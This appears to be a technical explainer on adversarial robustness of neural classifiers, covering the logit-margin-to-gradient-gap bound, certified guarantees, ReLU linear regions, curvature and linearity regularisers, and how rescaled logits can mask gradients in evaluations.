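# Logit margins, gradient norms and gradient alignment as routes to adversarial robustness

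## What does the linear robustness bound say?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give the same output when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Most research on it concerns image recognition. For example, an attacker can add a pattern to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, that changes a network's classification from whale to turtle. Researchers first reported such inputs, called adversarial examples, in deep image networks in 2013, and have been building and breaking defences against them ever since.

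Much of that work relies on a simple calculation. Before the attack, the correct class leads its rival by some amount, and the attack reduces that lead at some rate per unit of input change. Dividing the lead by the rate estimates how large a change the classifier can withstand. A defence can therefore try to increase the lead or reduce the rate, and there are two quite different ways to reduce the rate.

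### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

A classifier with K classes computes a score, called a logit, for each class, z_1 to z_K, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) rewrites this loss as log(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)), with the sum running over the wrong classes, which shows that ordinary training already pushes the correct logit above the others.

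The logit margin is the correct logit minus the highest other logit. Robustness is about the input margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that the two are very different despite their similar names. One pass through the network gives the exact logit margin, but computing the exact input margin of a deep network is infeasible.

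An input gradient is a vector of derivatives with respect to the input, one entry per pixel value. It can be the gradient of the loss, which most attacks follow, or of a single logit, ∇z_k, which the estimate below uses. Confusing the two causes problems, as the example of rescaled logits will show.

Measuring the size of a perturbation requires a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the perturbation's largest absolute entry, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 budget limits the size of the perturbation as a whole. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. On the handwritten digits of MNIST it is 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and the radius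 in its definition of an adversarial example, and acknowledges that neither norm perfectly models human perception.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that changes an image x to x + ε · sign(∇L), where L is the loss. Each pixel value moves up or down by the full budget ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller such steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

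PGD can fail to fool a model that is not robust, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, an attack called FAB that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true figure.

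Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues it solves

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack, in practice PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever images the attack produces.

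### Deriving the estimate

Take a classifier that scores an input by w · x, a weighted sum of pixel values. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by up to ε in the harmful direction, which moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, the change is εmn, so for a fixed budget per pixel it grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as the main cause of adversarial examples, at a time when the prevailing view blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their linear example, a logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

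Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) state in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that the clean score, signed so that positive means correct, must exceed ε‖w‖₁ for the classifier to survive such an attack. The largest safe budget is therefore the score divided by ‖w‖₁, which is the ratio in question for two classes and a linear decision boundary.

The logits of a deep network are not linear in the input. Close to a given x, though, each one behaves roughly like its first-order approximation, z_k(x + δ) ≈ z_k(x) + ∇z_k · δ. Write this out for the correct class y and a rival j, subtract, and the lead that remains after the attack is

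(z_y − z_j) + (∇z_y − ∇z_j) · δ

The attacker controls only δ, and wants the second term to be as negative as the budget permits.

By Hölder's inequality, the largest value of g · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε is exactly ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this in two lines. Replacing δ with −δ shows that the most negative value is −ε‖g‖_q. The q-norm is called the dual norm of the p-norm. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving the input along g, or directly against it to lower a score. The effect is ε times the Euclidean length of g, so ℓ2 is its own dual. An ℓ∞ attacker does best by changing every pixel by ε, matching the sign of each entry of g to raise a score or opposing it to lower one. The effect is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g.

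Within a budget of ε, then, the attacker can take at most ε‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖_q off the lead. Class j draws level when this amount equals z_y − z_j. One successful rival is enough, so the estimate is the smallest such budget over all of them:

ε_L = min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖_q

The denominator is the gradient gap between y and j. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the case that most experiments use, the formula becomes

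ε_L = min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

Several groups arrived at this ratio and used it for different purposes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used it in an iterative attack. Each step finds the rival with the smallest ratio, moves the image just far enough to reach that rival on the linear approximation, and recomputes the gradients, until the label flips. Elsayed and colleagues built a training loss on the ratio, and credit a 2015 paper by Huang and colleagues with deriving it independently. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, used it to examine why a defence works.

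For a linear classifier, the gradients are the same everywhere, and Hein and Andriushchenko show that the ratio ε_L is then the exact distance to the boundary. In a deep network, the gradients change as the attacker perturbs the input, so ε_L is an estimate. It becomes a guarantee only if the largest gradient gap in a neighbourhood of x replaces the gap at x itself.

The bound takes the minimum over all rival classes because the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit, may not be the one that the smallest perturbation can reach. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 3 with an ℓ1 gradient gap of 60, and leads a third class by 4 with a gap of 100. The ratios of lead to gap are 0.05 and 0.04, so the third class takes a smaller perturbation to reach, although its logit is lower. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, make a related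 point about a network's last layer, which is linear. In that layer, the distance to a rival class is the logit lead divided by the size of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The logit margin alone measures this distance only if every pair of weight vectors is equally far apart.

### Three levers

Shafahi and colleagues use the formula to identify three ways to make a classifier more robust. The most obvious is to raise the numerator, the logit gap. The second is to shrink the gradients of the logits, so that the attacker needs a larger change to move any score. The third is to raise gradient coherence, the cosine between the gradients of the correct logit and a rival logit. If the two gradients point the same way, an attacker who lowers z_y also lowers z_j, so the gap hardly changes, even when both gradients are large.

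Shrinking and aligning both act on the denominator. The ℓ2 norm shows how they share it. Let a and b be the gradients of the correct logit and the rival's, with angle θ between them. Then

‖a − b‖₂² = ‖a‖₂² + ‖b‖₂² − 2‖a‖₂‖b‖₂ cos θ

If two gradients of length 5 are at right angles, their cosine is 0 and their difference has length √(25 + 25) = 7.07. If the cosine rises to 0.9, the length of their difference falls to √(50 − 45) = 2.24. With a logit margin of 3, this increases the estimated ℓ2 distance to the boundary from 0.42 to 1.34 without shortening either gradient. To get the same improvement with the gradients still at right angles, a defence would have to cut both lengths from 5 to 1.58.

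Aligning two gradients cannot reduce the gap between them below the difference in their lengths. Gradients of length 5 and 10 that point in the same direction still leave a gap of 5. Shrinking both gradients has no such limit. Hein and Andriushchenko also note that small individual gradients guarantee a small gap, by the triangle inequality, but are not necessary for one. A defence that penalises every logit's gradient separately is therefore stricter than the ratio requires.

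The cosine formula applies to the ℓ2 norm, but most experiments use ℓ∞ budgets, where the denominator is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference. To make that norm small, the gradients have to cancel entry by entry, and the angle between them doesn't determine how well they do. In d dimensions, the ℓ1 norm of a vector lies between its ℓ2 norm and √d times that. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gradient difference with an ℓ2 norm of 2.24 can have an ℓ1 norm anywhere from 2.24, if a single pixel value accounts for all of it, to 124, if it is spread evenly over the image. With a margin of 3, the even spread gives an ℓ∞ estimate of 0.024. This is below the 8/255 (about 0.031) of a standard attack, so two gradients with a cosine of 0.9 can still leave the image open to one.

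### A worked example

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives the correct class a logit margin of 3 over the runner-up, with an ℓ1 gradient gap of 60, and assume that no other class is closer. The gap averages about 0.02 for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The estimate is ε_L = 3/60 = 0.05, or 12.75/255. An attacker with the standard budget of 8/255 can reduce the margin by about 1.9, so the prediction should not change. With the budget of 0.3 that researchers use on MNIST, the attacker could reduce it by 18, which is more than the whole margin.

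| Change to the classifier | Logit margin | ℓ1 gradient gap | ε_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 60 | 0.05 |
| Double the margin | 6 | 60 | 0.10 |
| Halve the gradient gap | 3 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Multiply every logit by ten | 30 | 600 | 0.05 |

Doubling the margin improves the bound as much as halving the gap, provided that each happens without changing the other. In the last row, multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the margin by ten, but it also multiplies every logit gradient, and therefore the gap, by ten, so the ratio of margin to gap stays the same. The decisions and their boundaries also stay the same, because the largest logit is still the largest at every input.

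The confidence does change, and with it the gradient of the loss. If the example had only two classes, a margin of 3 would give the correct one a probability of 95%. At a margin of 30, the probability falls short of 1 by about one part in ten trillion. The cross-entropy gradient for two classes is the logit gradient difference times that shortfall, so its ℓ1 norm drops from about 2.8 to less than a ten-billionth, although the logit gradients have grown. In exact arithmetic this would not affect FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs. On a computer, however, such small values can round to zero, and a gradient of zeros gives the attacker no direction.

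Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero and PGD was almost ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant changes no prediction, but it let the same attack produce a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. The original failure was an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the attack cannot find them. Croce and Hein proposed a new loss for the attacker to maximise, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the negative of the logit margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. Any common factor in the logits cancels, as it does in ε_L.

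Text classifiers show the same effect. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided the logits of a model trained on film reviews by a very small temperature, a constant applied just before the softmax. This left the model's decisions unchanged, so accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 88.96%. But accuracy rose from 20% to 59% under one word-substitution attack and from 20% to 66% under a character-level attack. Most of the gain vanished once the attacker rescaled the logits to a sensible temperature. The illusion can also arise by accident, because some adversarial training recipes normalise gradients. Raina and colleagues found that this step alone drove confidence to nearly 100% and inflated the robustness scores in the same way.

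Robustness claims tied to logit scale keep appearing. Recently, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) credited training at high temperatures with "enormous robustness" against untargeted, gradient-based attacks. A change of logit scale can weaken exactly these attacks. The claim may still be partly right, because a network trained at a different temperature learns different weights, and Raina and colleagues found some genuine robustness from higher training temperatures in text models. But the result needs to be retested with rescaled logits, or with attacks that logit scale doesn't affect, before it counts as a gain in input margin.

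A larger logit margin or smaller logit gradients alone are not enough to show that a model is more robust, since rescaling the logits can produce either. Rescaling doesn't change coherence, because a common factor doesn't affect the angles between gradients, but adding the same function of the input to every logit does change it, without changing any decision. The bound is a ratio of margin to gradient size, so a paper that reports only one of the two leaves out half of what is needed to calculate it. For example, the adversarially trained networks of Shafahi and colleagues had smaller logit gaps than the ordinary ones but were far more robust, because the gradient gaps had shrunk by much more. Ranking these models by margin alone would have put them in the wrong order.

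Within one model, however, the scale is the same for every image, so the margin can be informative if the gradient gap does not vary too much between images. Ngnawé and colleagues checked this on robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, using the FAB attack to estimate the input margin of each test image. In most of the models, images with larger logit margins also lay farther from the boundary, with correlations of up to 0.86. In two of the CIFAR-10 models, the correlation was much weaker, and the logit margin poorly predicted which images an attacker could cause the model to misclassify.

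## How accurate is the bound, and when is it a guarantee?

Because ε_L uses only the gradients at the unperturbed image, the margin can shrink faster or more slowly under attack than the formula assumes. In the worked example, a margin of 3 and a gradient gap of 60 gave an estimate of 0.05. If the rate at which the attack reduces the margin climbs steadily from 60 at the image to 90 at the boundary, it averages 75, so the margin reaches zero at 3/75 = 0.04 and the estimate was too high. If the rate instead falls steadily from 60 to 30, it averages 45, and the attacker needs a perturbation of size 0.067 unless another direction reaches the boundary sooner.

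### Testing the estimate

Shafahi and colleagues checked the ratio on four networks. They predicted each network's accuracy by counting the test images whose ε_L exceeded the attacker's budget, then compared the prediction with the network's accuracy under two one-step attacks. One attack followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and the other followed the gradient of the logit margin.

| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Predicted accuracy | One-step attack on the loss | One-step attack on the logits |
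|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the predicted accuracy is within about one percentage point of the measured accuracy under both attacks. This is weaker support than it looks, because a one-step attack on the logits moves the image in the direction the formula assumes. The match mainly shows that this network's logits stay close to linear in that direction. A stronger attack can search for a better direction, and under 20-step PGD the same network kept only 45.84% accuracy. At least nine in every hundred test images are therefore robust according to the ratio but can be misclassified under attack.

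On MNIST the error seems to go the other way. The predicted accuracy was 56.73%, but the adversarially trained network kept 93.20% under 40-step PGD. Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.50%. The true figure could be lower, since attacks only give upper bounds on robust accuracy, but a gap of more than 30 points suggests that ε_L is too pessimistic. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the MNIST budget being about ten times larger, which lets the gradients change more.

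The permitted range of pixel values probably contributes too. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are pure black, and an attacker who has to submit a valid image can't darken them any further, but ε_L still includes the effect of darkening them. Hein and Andriushchenko showed how to correct the linear estimate. An ℓ∞ attacker moves each pixel value by t in the harmful direction, or by as much as the range allows if that is less. The corrected estimate is the smallest t at which the combined effect equals the margin. Sorting the pixels by how far each can move makes this fast to compute, even for large images.

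*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) also found that the first-order formula used by Elsayed and colleagues significantly underestimated the distance to the closest point on the boundary, except for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary. Moving along the gradient direction until the prediction flipped gave a much better estimate, although the closest boundary point could lie in a different direction.

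So the estimate can err in either direction, and a good match in overall accuracy doesn't show that it is right about individual images. A guarantee requires controlling the gradients at every point the attacker can reach.

### The Hein–Andriushchenko theorem

Hein and Andriushchenko did this in 2017. Let x be an image that the classifier assigns to class y, and assume that the logits have continuous gradients. For a radius R, define G_j(R) as the largest gradient gap between y and a rival j anywhere within distance R of x:

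G_j(R) = max over u with ‖u − x‖_p ≤ R of ‖∇z_y(u) − ∇z_j(u)‖_q

Then no perturbation with a p-norm below

α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / G_j(R) }

can change the prediction. The fraction is the familiar ratio, with the gap at x replaced by the worst gap in the neighbourhood.

The proof follows the lead along a straight line from x to x + δ, where δ is any perturbation of size at most R. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the lead over class j at the end of the line is

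(z_y − z_j) + ∫₀¹ (∇z_y(x + tδ) − ∇z_j(x + tδ)) · δ dt

By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is at least −‖δ‖_p times the gradient gap at x + tδ. That gap is at most G_j(R), because every point on the line lies within R of x. The final lead is therefore at least (z_y − z_j) − ‖δ‖_p G_j(R), which is positive when ‖δ‖_p < (z_y − z_j)/G_j(R). If ‖δ‖_p is below the smallest such ratio over the rivals, the lead over every rival stays positive.

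The argument covers only perturbations of size R or less, because steeper gradients may lie outside the ball. This is why the theorem caps the result at R. Any R gives a valid guarantee, so one is free to pick the best. Suppose that in the worked example the largest gap grows with the radius as follows:

| Radius R | Largest gradient gap within R | Margin ÷ gap | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
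| 0.02 | 67.5 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 | 75 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.08 | 90 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

At a radius of 0.02, the cap keeps the guarantee below the ratio. At 0.08, the ball includes gradients steep enough to lower the ratio. The guarantee is largest when the radius equals the ratio, and a binary search finds that point. Here the guarantee is 0.04, compared with the one-point estimate of 0.05 and the 0.031 used by a standard attack.

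For a linear classifier, α equals the true distance to the decision boundary because both steps of the proof are exact. The gradients do not vary with the input, so the largest gap in the ball is the gap at x, and R can be arbitrarily large. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality for the attacker's best perturbation, which reduces the lead to exactly zero at size α.

A deep network's largest gap is hard to compute, but an upper bound on it still gives a valid, though smaller, guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a bound for networks with one hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU units described below. If a hidden unit is off at x and no small perturbation can switch it on, it adds very little to the gap nearby. A global bound has to hold for every input, so it must allow for all the units being fully on.

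In networks with 1,024 hidden units, the global guarantee was smaller than the local one in every setting. On average, it was 69% of the local one for MNIST with no regularisation and only 13% for CIFAR-10 with dropout. This gap is to be expected because a good robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes, so its steepest slope anywhere is a poor guide to the slope near a typical image.

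The drawback is cost. The local bound has to follow almost every path through the network separately, which rapidly becomes impractical as layers are added. Hein and Andriushchenko computed no guarantees for the 32-layer network in their own experiments, and left tight bounds for deep networks as an open problem. (Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant avoid much of this computation.)

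### Linear regions in ReLU networks

Most of the networks in this literature use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Each unit is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. While no unit switches, the whole network is an affine function of the image, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write its linear part as

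F = W_L Σ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Σ_1 W_1

where each W is a layer's weight matrix and each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of images into many flat-sided regions and applies a different affine function in each. The logit gradients are constant inside a region and jump at its edges.

This gives a test for when ε_L is exact. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) computes the distance d_B from an image to the nearest edge of its region. It divides the absolute value of each hidden unit's input by the dual norm of that input's gradient, and d_B is the smallest result. This is the same lead-over-rate calculation as before, but for the point where a unit switches rather than where the classification changes. If ε_L is no larger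 than d_B, the attacker reaches the decision boundary before any unit switches, so ε_L is exactly the distance to it. If d_B is smaller, the prediction still can't change within d_B, so the smaller of the two distances is always a guarantee.

In ordinary networks, the test almost never shows ε_L to be exact. Croce and colleagues found that, for ℓ2 perturbations and ordinary training, it did so for 0.02% of test images on a fully connected MNIST network and at most 1.12% on any network they tried. For convolutional networks, the standard type for images, the share was 0.00% on all three datasets. Nearly every image is so close to the edge of its region that the attacker crosses into other regions on the way to the boundary.

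Croce and colleagues therefore trained networks to have larger regions. Their maximum-margin regulariser adds this penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D)

Here d_D is ε_L with a sign, positive if the image is on the correct side of the decision boundary and negative if not. The first term pushes the region's edges away until they are γ_B from the image, and the second does the same for the decision boundary, with target γ_D. In practice, the loss averages over several of the nearest edges and boundaries early in training and fewer later, which speeds up training.

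For fully connected networks, the regulariser had a large effect on some datasets. On German traffic signs, the share of test images with a provably exact distance rose from 1.12% to 99.97%, but on MNIST it reached only 0.20%. The share stayed at or near zero for all the convolutional networks. Croce and colleagues used the exact distances to check a popular attack, which tries to find the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction. For 18.5% of the traffic signs, its perturbation was at least 10% longer than necessary.

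Larger regions also help other verification methods, which slow down when many units might switch. Results for convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with a small ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 show the difference between resisting attacks and having a proof of robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
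|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Maximum-margin regulariser | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Regulariser and adversarial | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training alone produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well, but most of that resistance was unproven. The regulariser closed most of the gap between observed and proven robustness, but clean accuracy was about eight percentage points lower than with adversarial training.

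Croce and colleagues also tried the penalty without its first term, so that it rewarded a larger ε_L but not larger linear regions. This reduced the average provable ℓ2 distance for a ten-layer traffic-sign network from 0.64 to 0.12. Increasing ε_L at the training images did little to guarantee robustness around them. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), developed concurrently, also aimed to enlarge the linear regions around training points.

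Johnson and Rim provide recent evidence of how large a perturbation can be before the affine description of a single region fails. They trained MNIST networks against sensitive directions computed from the weights and the units' states at the original image, without a PGD search. The results matched adversarial training with 40 PGD steps when the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was at most 1.2% of the image's norm. With larger budgets, 40-step training was better, which they attribute to perturbations leaving the region where the affine description holds. They don't claim that these limits apply to higher-resolution images.

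### Penalising curvature

A network can have tiny linear regions and still be close to linear across all the perturbations the attacker is allowed, if the gradients change only slightly from one region to the next. This is weaker than being exactly affine, but training can achieve it in large networks.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training sharply reduced the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its input gradient changes. They measured curvature at 100 test images before and after training a network further on adversarial examples. Because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero inside every linear region, they compared gradients a small but finite distance apart.

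The extra training also narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, one step can produce most of the increase in loss that twenty steps can.

Their theorem relates curvature to robustness for two classes and ℓ2 perturbations. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to reach the decision boundary, g the loss gradient at x, and ν the largest curvature in any direction, which they assume is not negative. If a quadratic approximation to the loss is exact, the smallest successful perturbation r* satisfies

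‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The right-hand side approaches the linear estimate, c/‖g‖, as ν approaches zero, and shrinks as ν grows. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In the adversarially trained network, the two directions were nearly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.90.

The bound uses a quadratic approximation, so it is not a guarantee. It becomes one if we replace ν with a proven upper limit on the curvature throughout the neighbourhood. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derived such limits for networks with smooth activation functions. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) computed them layer by layer, which scales better, and tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

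To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for it directly. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds a multiple of

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

to the loss L, where z is the sign of the loss gradient scaled to unit length and h is a small step. The penalty measures how much the gradient changes along z. Penalising curvature in every direction would be too expensive, and the gradient direction is usually one of the most curved. The penalty takes two backward passes through the network, compared with around ten for a strong attack, and they applied it to already trained networks for 20 epochs.

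CURE raised a large CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 41.4% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and a smaller network reached 36.3%. Adversarial training gave 45.8% on the large network and 43.7% on the smaller one, so CURE recovered most of the benefit without training on adversarial examples. This supports the view that low curvature is a large part of why adversarial training works, though it leaves several points unexplained.

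Making networks more linear improves their robustness, even though Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. These findings are compatible because a linear function is easy to attack only when its slope is steep. Reducing curvature also keeps the slope from becoming much steeper near the training image.

### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear approximation itself. They define

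γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|

which is the largest difference within the budget between the true loss and its linear prediction. For every allowed δ, the triangle inequality gives

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

An attacker can therefore raise the loss only as much as the gradient predicts, plus γ. This would be a guarantee if γ were known exactly. Qin and colleagues estimate it with a few steps of gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum, so their method offers no certificate. Their local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises

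L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ* · ∇L(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the search found the largest error, and λ and μ are weights.

In networks trained against PGD with one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 0.0%. These networks had learned a loss surface so jagged that a short attack could not find the adversarial examples. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to about 46%. LLR reached 44.5% with only two steps, using the γ penalty alone.

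A nearly linear loss is a stricter condition than nearly linear logits. In the worked example with two classes, suppose the logits are exactly linear, so the boundary is exactly 0.05 away. The loss is 0.049 at the image and 0.693 at the boundary, and its gradient at the image has an ℓ1 norm of about 2.8. Extrapolating the loss in a straight line puts the boundary 0.23 away, more than four times the true distance. The cross-entropy function is curved, so the loss can stay close to linear only if the logits don't change much.

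Qin and colleagues prove a version of this. Apart from an approximation error, |δ · ∇L(x)| is at most √(2γ/p_y), where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. If γ is 0.1 and p_y is close to 1, the linear estimate of the rise in the loss is at most about 0.45. The penalty therefore shrinks the loss gradient as well as making the linear estimate more accurate, so the robustness of LLR networks can't be attributed to linearity alone.

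On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an LLR network kept 52.81% accuracy under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, while an adversarially trained network with the same architecture kept 49.79%. Under a weaker attack, adversarial training did slightly better, with 55.26% to LLR's 54.95%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LLR kept 47.0% at 4/255 after 7 hours of training, and adversarial training kept 39.7% after 36 hours. LLR's advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both methods kept about 6% and LLR had much lower clean accuracy. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 test images and found that the strongest attack required too much computation to run.

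Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the published CIFAR-10 models:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Originally reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, smaller network | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, larger network | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

CURE lost two to three points, about as much as adversarial training did, while several other defences in the same test lost more than 20. LLR lost nothing, partly because Qin and colleagues had already used a very thorough attack. Neither method had relied heavily on gradient masking. LLR led the older adversarially trained network by almost nine points, but its lead was three points in the comparison on equal architectures, so the larger figure exaggerates what the penalty contributes.

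More recent work also uses linearity penalties to support adversarial training. One-step adversarial training is cheap but prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. GradAlign, which aligns gradients at nearby points, is one remedy. Another is Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024 and *SORA* (2026) describes. ELLE picks two random points x_a and x_b within the budget and a random point x_c on the line between them, a fraction α of the way from x_a to x_b. The penalty is

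|L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(x_a) − αL(x_b)|²

ELLE's penalty is zero if the loss is linear along the line it checks. Computing the penalty takes three forward passes and no search for the worst perturbation, so it needs less compute than LLR's γ but can miss a sharp bend in the loss that an attacker would find. According to *SORA*, ELLE prevents catastrophic overfitting even with large perturbation budgets and long training runs.

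## Does a larger logit margin make a classifier more robust?

Ordinary training already enlarges the logit margin, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct logit moves further ahead of the others, yet the resulting networks have almost no robust accuracy. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.5% of clean test images correctly, but 0.00% under the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

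The ratio ε_L explains how both can be true. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 10, which for two classes means near-certainty. By the linear estimate, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still change the prediction if the ℓ1 gradient gap exceeds about 319, an average of only about 0.1 per pixel value. Cross-entropy depends only on the logits at the training image, so it doesn't limit how steeply they change nearby. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can also lower the loss by scaling up every logit by the same factor, which doesn't move the decision boundary.

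### What adversarial training does to each term

Adversarial training shrank the logit margins of Shafahi and colleagues' networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas it should have increased them if robustness came from large margins. ε_L rose only because the gradient gap shrank far more than the margins did. Gradient coherence also rose slightly, but most of the gain came from smaller gradients.

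The logits also shrank, and they shrank more when training used a stronger attack. For MNIST, the two attacks compared were 40 small PGD steps and two large ones. This overall shrinkage explains part of the fall in the margin but not all of it, so adversarial training does more than rescale the network's output.

Shafahi and colleagues trace the smaller margins to the cross-entropy loss. A network under attack makes more mistakes, and cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake heavily, so the loss is lowest when the margins reflect the lower accuracy. A two-class calculation makes this concrete. Suppose a network gives its preferred class a lead of m on a group of perturbed images, and the preferred class is correct for a share q of them. The average loss is

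q · log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − q) · log(1 + e^m)

which is smallest at m = log(q/(1 − q)). If the network is right 99.9% of the time, the best lead is 6.9. At 90% it is 2.2, and at 60% only 0.4. Any larger lead costs more on the mistakes than it saves on the correct answers.

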